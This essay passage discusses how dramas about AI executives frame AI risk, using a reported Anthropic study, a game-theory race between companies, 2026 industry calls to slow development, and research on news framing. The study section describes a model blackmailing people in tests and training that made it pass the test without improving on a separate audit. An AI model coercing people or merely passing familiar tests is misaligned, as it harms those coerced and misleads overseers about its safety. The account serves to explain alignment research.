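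The researchers generated thousands of similar temptations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. Training on responses in which the model also gave ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 percent.

The researchers also ran a separate audit of many kinds of misbehaviour unlike the practice cases, and training on cases like the test did not improve those results. A company that looked only at the test could have announced that the problem was fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations.

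One likely reason is that different lessons can fit the same examples, as with the AI trained to paint a house red. If every practice case involves a compromising email, "never use people's emails against them" fits as well as "never coerce people". Practice also makes the test less useful as a warning, because an AI can then pass by memorising the cases.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training material that looked much less like the test. They trained the model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This matched the best result from test-like material with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it also improved the audit scores. Fictional stories about AI systems that behave well helped too. The researchers think Claude most likely learned to expect bad behaviour from AI characters from science fiction, so some writers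 may have unknowingly contributed to the fault. Their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tried.

Nobody in this account lied or wanted a bad result, and a kinder chief executive would have got the same 15 percent. A dramatist would have little to show except people looking at a chart, and would have to make the audience care about the difference between two test scores. Someone who had learned from *Artificial* that AI is dangerous because Altman is slippery would not expect this kind of failure.

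Character did matter in one respect, because somebody decided to run the second audit and publish an awkward result. A company in a hurry might have stopped at 1 percent. In an essay excerpted by Lockwood, Dario Amodei wrote that commercial competition would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", or risks from AI systems that act on their own.

### A race between two companies

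Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to speed up or slow down, for example by testing every new model for three more months. The scores in this table are invented and combine a company's profits with its own losses from accidents. Higher scores are better.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| A speeds up | A 8, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by speeding up and 6 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 3 by speeding up and 0 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by speeding up, and the same is true for B. So both speed up and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

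Now suppose A's directors replace their chief executive with a more cautious one, who reads every safety report and worries about them. If her directors and investors judge her by the same scores, she still has to choose between 8 and 6, or between 3 and 0. She speeds up, and so does B. Her staff may trust her more than her predecessor, but the models come out on the same dates.

The result can change if she values safety enough to alter the payoffs. For example, she might add her own points for slowing down because she could not live with having caused a disaster.

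| Points she adds | If B slows down | If B speeds up | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 for slowing, 8 for speeding | 1 for slowing, 3 for speeding | Speeds up |
| 2.5 | 8.5 for slowing, 8 for speeding | 2.5 for slowing, 3 for speeding | Whatever B does |
| 4 | 10 for slowing, 8 for speeding | 4 for slowing, 3 for speeding | Slows down |

With 4 extra points, she slows down alone. B keeps going and now gets 8 instead of 3, while A's business score drops to 0. Only one company is rushing, which may reduce the danger, but that company will probably build the most advanced model. A's investors may also look for another chief executive.

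With 2.5 points she would slow down if B did, but B speeds up anyway, so nothing changes. If B then appoints someone who also adds 2.5 points, the two companies can slow down together, and neither leader would want to speed up alone. But both companies could also keep speeding up, because each leader would slow down only if she believed the other would too.

A law could change the payoffs for every kind of leader. If the government imposed a 4-point penalty for speeding up, a company that sped up would get 4 points instead of 8 if the other company slowed down, and −1 instead of 3 if it did not. Slowing down would still bring 6 or 0 in those two cases, so even a leader who cared nothing about safety would choose it.

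Real competition is more complicated than the table. Companies make this choice repeatedly, so they can retaliate against a competitor that cheats. More than two companies compete, and some safety work helps to sell the product. The table also leaves out the possibility that a leader could change the scores by persuading investors, customers or legislators.

### What the heads of AI companies did in 2026

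On Saturday 12 September 2026, four men who had competed for years endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

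These endorsements don't reveal much about the men's characters. In the first table, even a leader who adds no points for safety prefers 6 to 3, so he could sincerely call for everyone to slow down and then speed up his own work. A leader who adds 2.5 points would make the same statement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that this was another attempt at "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves. Only a leader who adds 4 points would slow down alone and pass his test. A leader who adds 2.5 points would fail it even if sincere.

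Anthropic did take a small step by itself. On 30 November it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed a stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei proposed a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. This difference is consistent with the table, since a company will accept a longer delay if its competitors have to accept it too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

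The table fits less well with Parekh's report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors who saw the wait as a sacrifice should have sold. Buyers may have thought that 14 days was too short to matter, or that Amodei's proposed rules would cost competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after the first essay VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Sacks objected that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules more easily than firms that make many small models. His objection is also about structure, since Amodei could be entirely honest and still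 propose rules that happen to help Anthropic.

American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei accepts that American firms can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Employees of AI companies sent a letter to the US government in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), which makes sense if they thought their bosses could not solve the problem alone.

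A film that stopped on the evening of 12 September would end happily, with four rivals reconciled. The following weeks would be harder to film, but they show more clearly why agreement among the leaders was not enough.

### Iyengar's experiments on blame

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar asked whether the way television presents a problem changes whom viewers hold responsible for it. He distinguished episodic news, which might cover poverty through one family that cannot pay for heating, from thematic news, which might cover it through the poverty rate and cuts to welfare.

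Iyengar's 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?* covers crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, he recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, to answer questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about four of these issues. He separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it, since a viewer might blame nobody for a drought and still expect the government to bring water.

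Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that episodic news leads viewers to hold individuals responsible for national problems such as poverty and terrorism. He argued that it also obscures the connection between those problems and political leaders' actions. After watching a news story about a family without heating, for example, viewers would be more likely to blame the family and less likely to think about welfare cuts.

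The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, note that episodic stories about poor people shifted blame in the predicted direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. They also cite an objection by Dhavan Shah and colleagues that Iyengar's episodic stories combined a focus on one event with a focus on individuals. Film-makers can separate the two. For example, a film about five days in November 2023 could spend much of its time on the legal powers of OpenAI's board.

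Springer and Harwood then ran their own experiment with 197 students, most of whom read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the American public pension. In one version, a 73-year-old chief executive retiring by choice made the case. Another used a 65-year-old whose memory problems were forcing him to retire. A third used statistics instead of a person, and a control group read about bees.

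Students who read about either retiree were more in favour of abolishing Social Security than those who read the statistics. Reading about the chief executive also made students more inclined to see retirement as each person's own responsibility, and those who thought so were more negative about Social Security. Reading about the other retiree did not have this effect. The difference is hard to explain, because students thought the two men equally typical of older people. The result applies only loosely to films about Altman, because the chief executive was an example of someone who didn't need a pension, and nobody suggested that he had caused the system's problems.

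A later test found even less evidence of a framing effect. Simmons (2019), a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, studied reactions to a police shooting. His episodic version emphasised the officer's excellent record, and his thematic version the racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected the episodic version to reduce blame, but the results were inconclusive. People's race and political views clearly affected whom they blamed.

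If Iyengar is right, people who watch a film about one AI executive should be more likely to blame the danger on his character, and to say that replacing him would remove it, than people who watch a structural film about the same events. No experiment has tested this with such a film. The effect could be larger than in Iyengar's studies, because a feature film is much longer than a news item and many viewers have no other explanation of AI risk. But Simmons's results suggest that viewers' existing opinions, for example of rich technologists, could matter more than the frame. An admiring film such as *The Thinking Game* should lead viewers to credit the leader, and perhaps to believe that the technology is safe as long as he is in charge.

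### Why individuals still matter

Holding an executive responsible is sometimes correct, because a few executives have a great deal of influence on how companies develop AI, whereas a family without heating has almost no influence on the poverty rate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and on the societies that govern it. He thinks, for example, that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

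Some leaders are also harder to dismiss than the cautious chief executive in the example. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him for slowing down. If he added 4 points for safety, he could act on it for years. A film about his values would then be about one of the causes of AI risk. After watching *Artificial*, Cheshire acknowledged that Altman was not the only billionaire making the decisions, but wondered whether we really want the planet's future in his hands.

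Honesty matters in the race because two leaders who each add 2.5 points can slow down together only if they believe each other. If one has a reputation for deceiving people, an agreement to slow down may fail even though both want it.

Outside oversight also depends on candour. Amodei wants independent audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies, which would reduce the need to take executives at their word. But evaluators cannot test a model they do not know about. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their most powerful unreleased models can no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting in his November essay. The public learned what the employees thought only after a journalist reported it, so it is reasonable for a dramatist to care whether executives tell the truth.

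Structural explanations can also serve as excuses. An executive who says that competition left him no choice asks the audience to treat the incentives as fixed. But he may have helped create them by raising money on the promise of winning the race, or by lobbying against a rule that would have slowed everyone down, and a good drama can show him doing so.

Finally, stories about individuals hold people's attention. Springer and Harwood cite earlier research showing that episodic stories are more engaging, and *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* achieved in days what years of reporting had not. A film about structural causes explains little to viewers who switch it off after ten minutes. The Tow Center's *Traps of Styles and Tactics*, a critique of writing about technology, warns that a narrow focus on personalities can miss important context, but adds that criticism of individuals can correct the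 hero stories that technology companies tell.

These are good reasons to make a film about whether Altman is honest, but they do little to explain why Claude passed one test and did no better on the other. A film-maker who wants viewers to understand alignment has to explain it as well.

### Can a hostile portrait be flattering?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and turns them into warnings. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw links the idea to an argument by the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta has told investors that it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow likens to claiming to own a mind-control ray. He argues that critics who warn the public about this power help Meta advertise it.

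Vice applied the term to AI in a podcast, noting that people who say a technology could ruin us all are sometimes selling something. The trailer for *Artificial* is open to the same charge. Garfield's Altman predicts that countries will fall and industries will collapse, which an investor could easily take as a sign of a very large market. Portraying Altman as a villain who can end the world also makes him seem much grander than a man who runs a company with high costs and strong competitors.

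Vinsel later criticised scholars for studying technologies that are still mostly hype while neglecting ones that already hurt people, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. *Ghost in the Machine* comes closer to what he wants because it covers exploited workers and pollution.

A claim can be good for business and also be true. A company that sells smoke alarms has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, but the danger is real. The important question is whether anyone other than the seller can check the claim. In 2021 it was reasonable to suspect that companies were greatly exaggerating what AI could do. Since then, an OpenAI system has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with a proof that others can check by computer.

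The evidence of danger is harder to check, because much of it comes from the companies themselves. Still, Anthropic gained no obvious advantage by publishing a training method that failed its own audit. Not all warnings help a company raise money, either. Berkowitz reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons, but postponing a share sale does not look like an attempt to profit from fear.

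Vinsel's complaint is more convincing when applied to how founders are portrayed. No founder could have made Claude pass the audit through willpower, and none of the four men who endorsed a slowdown in September could bring it about alone. A script that showed these limits would be more accurate and less flattering to them.

### How to show the person and the structure together

Film-makers have already done this with other subjects. In *Margin Call* (2011), a junior analyst at an investment bank discovers one evening that its losses could destroy it. The news passes through the head of trading and several more senior managers to the chief executive, who decides to sell the worthless assets before other banks find out. The audience sees the same choice from each person's position. Everyone has a reason to go along with the sale, and the man who objected most is running it by morning.

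A writer could treat a month of extra testing for an AI model in the same way. The engineer wants the month because she has seen something odd. The finance director knows each week costs millions, and a salesman has promised the model to a hospital. Someone at a competing company hears about the delay and moves a launch forward. Viewers would understand why the extra testing doesn't happen even if they liked everyone involved.

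Another technique is to put a new character in the same job. In the television series *The Wire*, police commanders in Baltimore manipulate crime figures because the mayor needs the figures to fall. A reformer, Tommy Carcetti, promises to stop this and wins the election. By the final season he wants to be governor, needs better figures, and puts the same pressure on the police. Viewers who blamed the previous mayor have to reconsider. In a series about an AI company, the cautious chief executive from the race could make the same decisions as her predecessor, even though the audience has good reason to trust her.

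An official can be a useful main character because the job involves dealing with several companies at once. *Too Big to Fail* (2011) follows Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary, through the financial crisis of 2008. He wants the big banks to accept government money, but any bank that takes it alone will look weak. So he calls nine of their chief executives into one room and presses them to take it together. The scene uses famous bankers to explain a coordination problem in a few minutes. The AI equivalent would follow someone who hears from each leading laboratory that it is willing to slow down if the others do so first.

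Some writers have tried making a whole community the subject. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a contest for television scripts that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, helped set up. The winning entry is set in a town where AI serves all residents equally, until a murder unsettles them. This shifts attention from the inventor to the people who live with the invention. But the contest asked for fair and hopeful uses of AI, so its scripts may do more to help people imagine a good future than to explain how today's companies behave.

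The best character for explaining a technical failure is probably a scientist or engineer who has to find out what went wrong. In the final episode of *Chernobyl* (2019), the chemist Valery Legasov testifies at a trial, using red and blue cards to show what raised and lowered the reactor's power. He explains that the shutdown button pushed in rods with graphite tips, which briefly increased the power and caused the explosion. The series has a bullying supervisor for viewers to hate, but they also learn that the state had chosen a cheap design and concealed the flaw, so the operators didn't know the reactor could explode.

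Anthropic's training problem would suit the same treatment. An engineer spends months working on a model that blackmails people in tests, and the blackmail rate drops from 22 percent to 1 percent. Her team celebrates, and the company sets a release date. That night a colleague runs a different set of tests and finds the model is no better than before. The engineer now has to explain to her chief executive, who is sensible and well-meaning, why the 1 percent score doesn't show that the model is safe.
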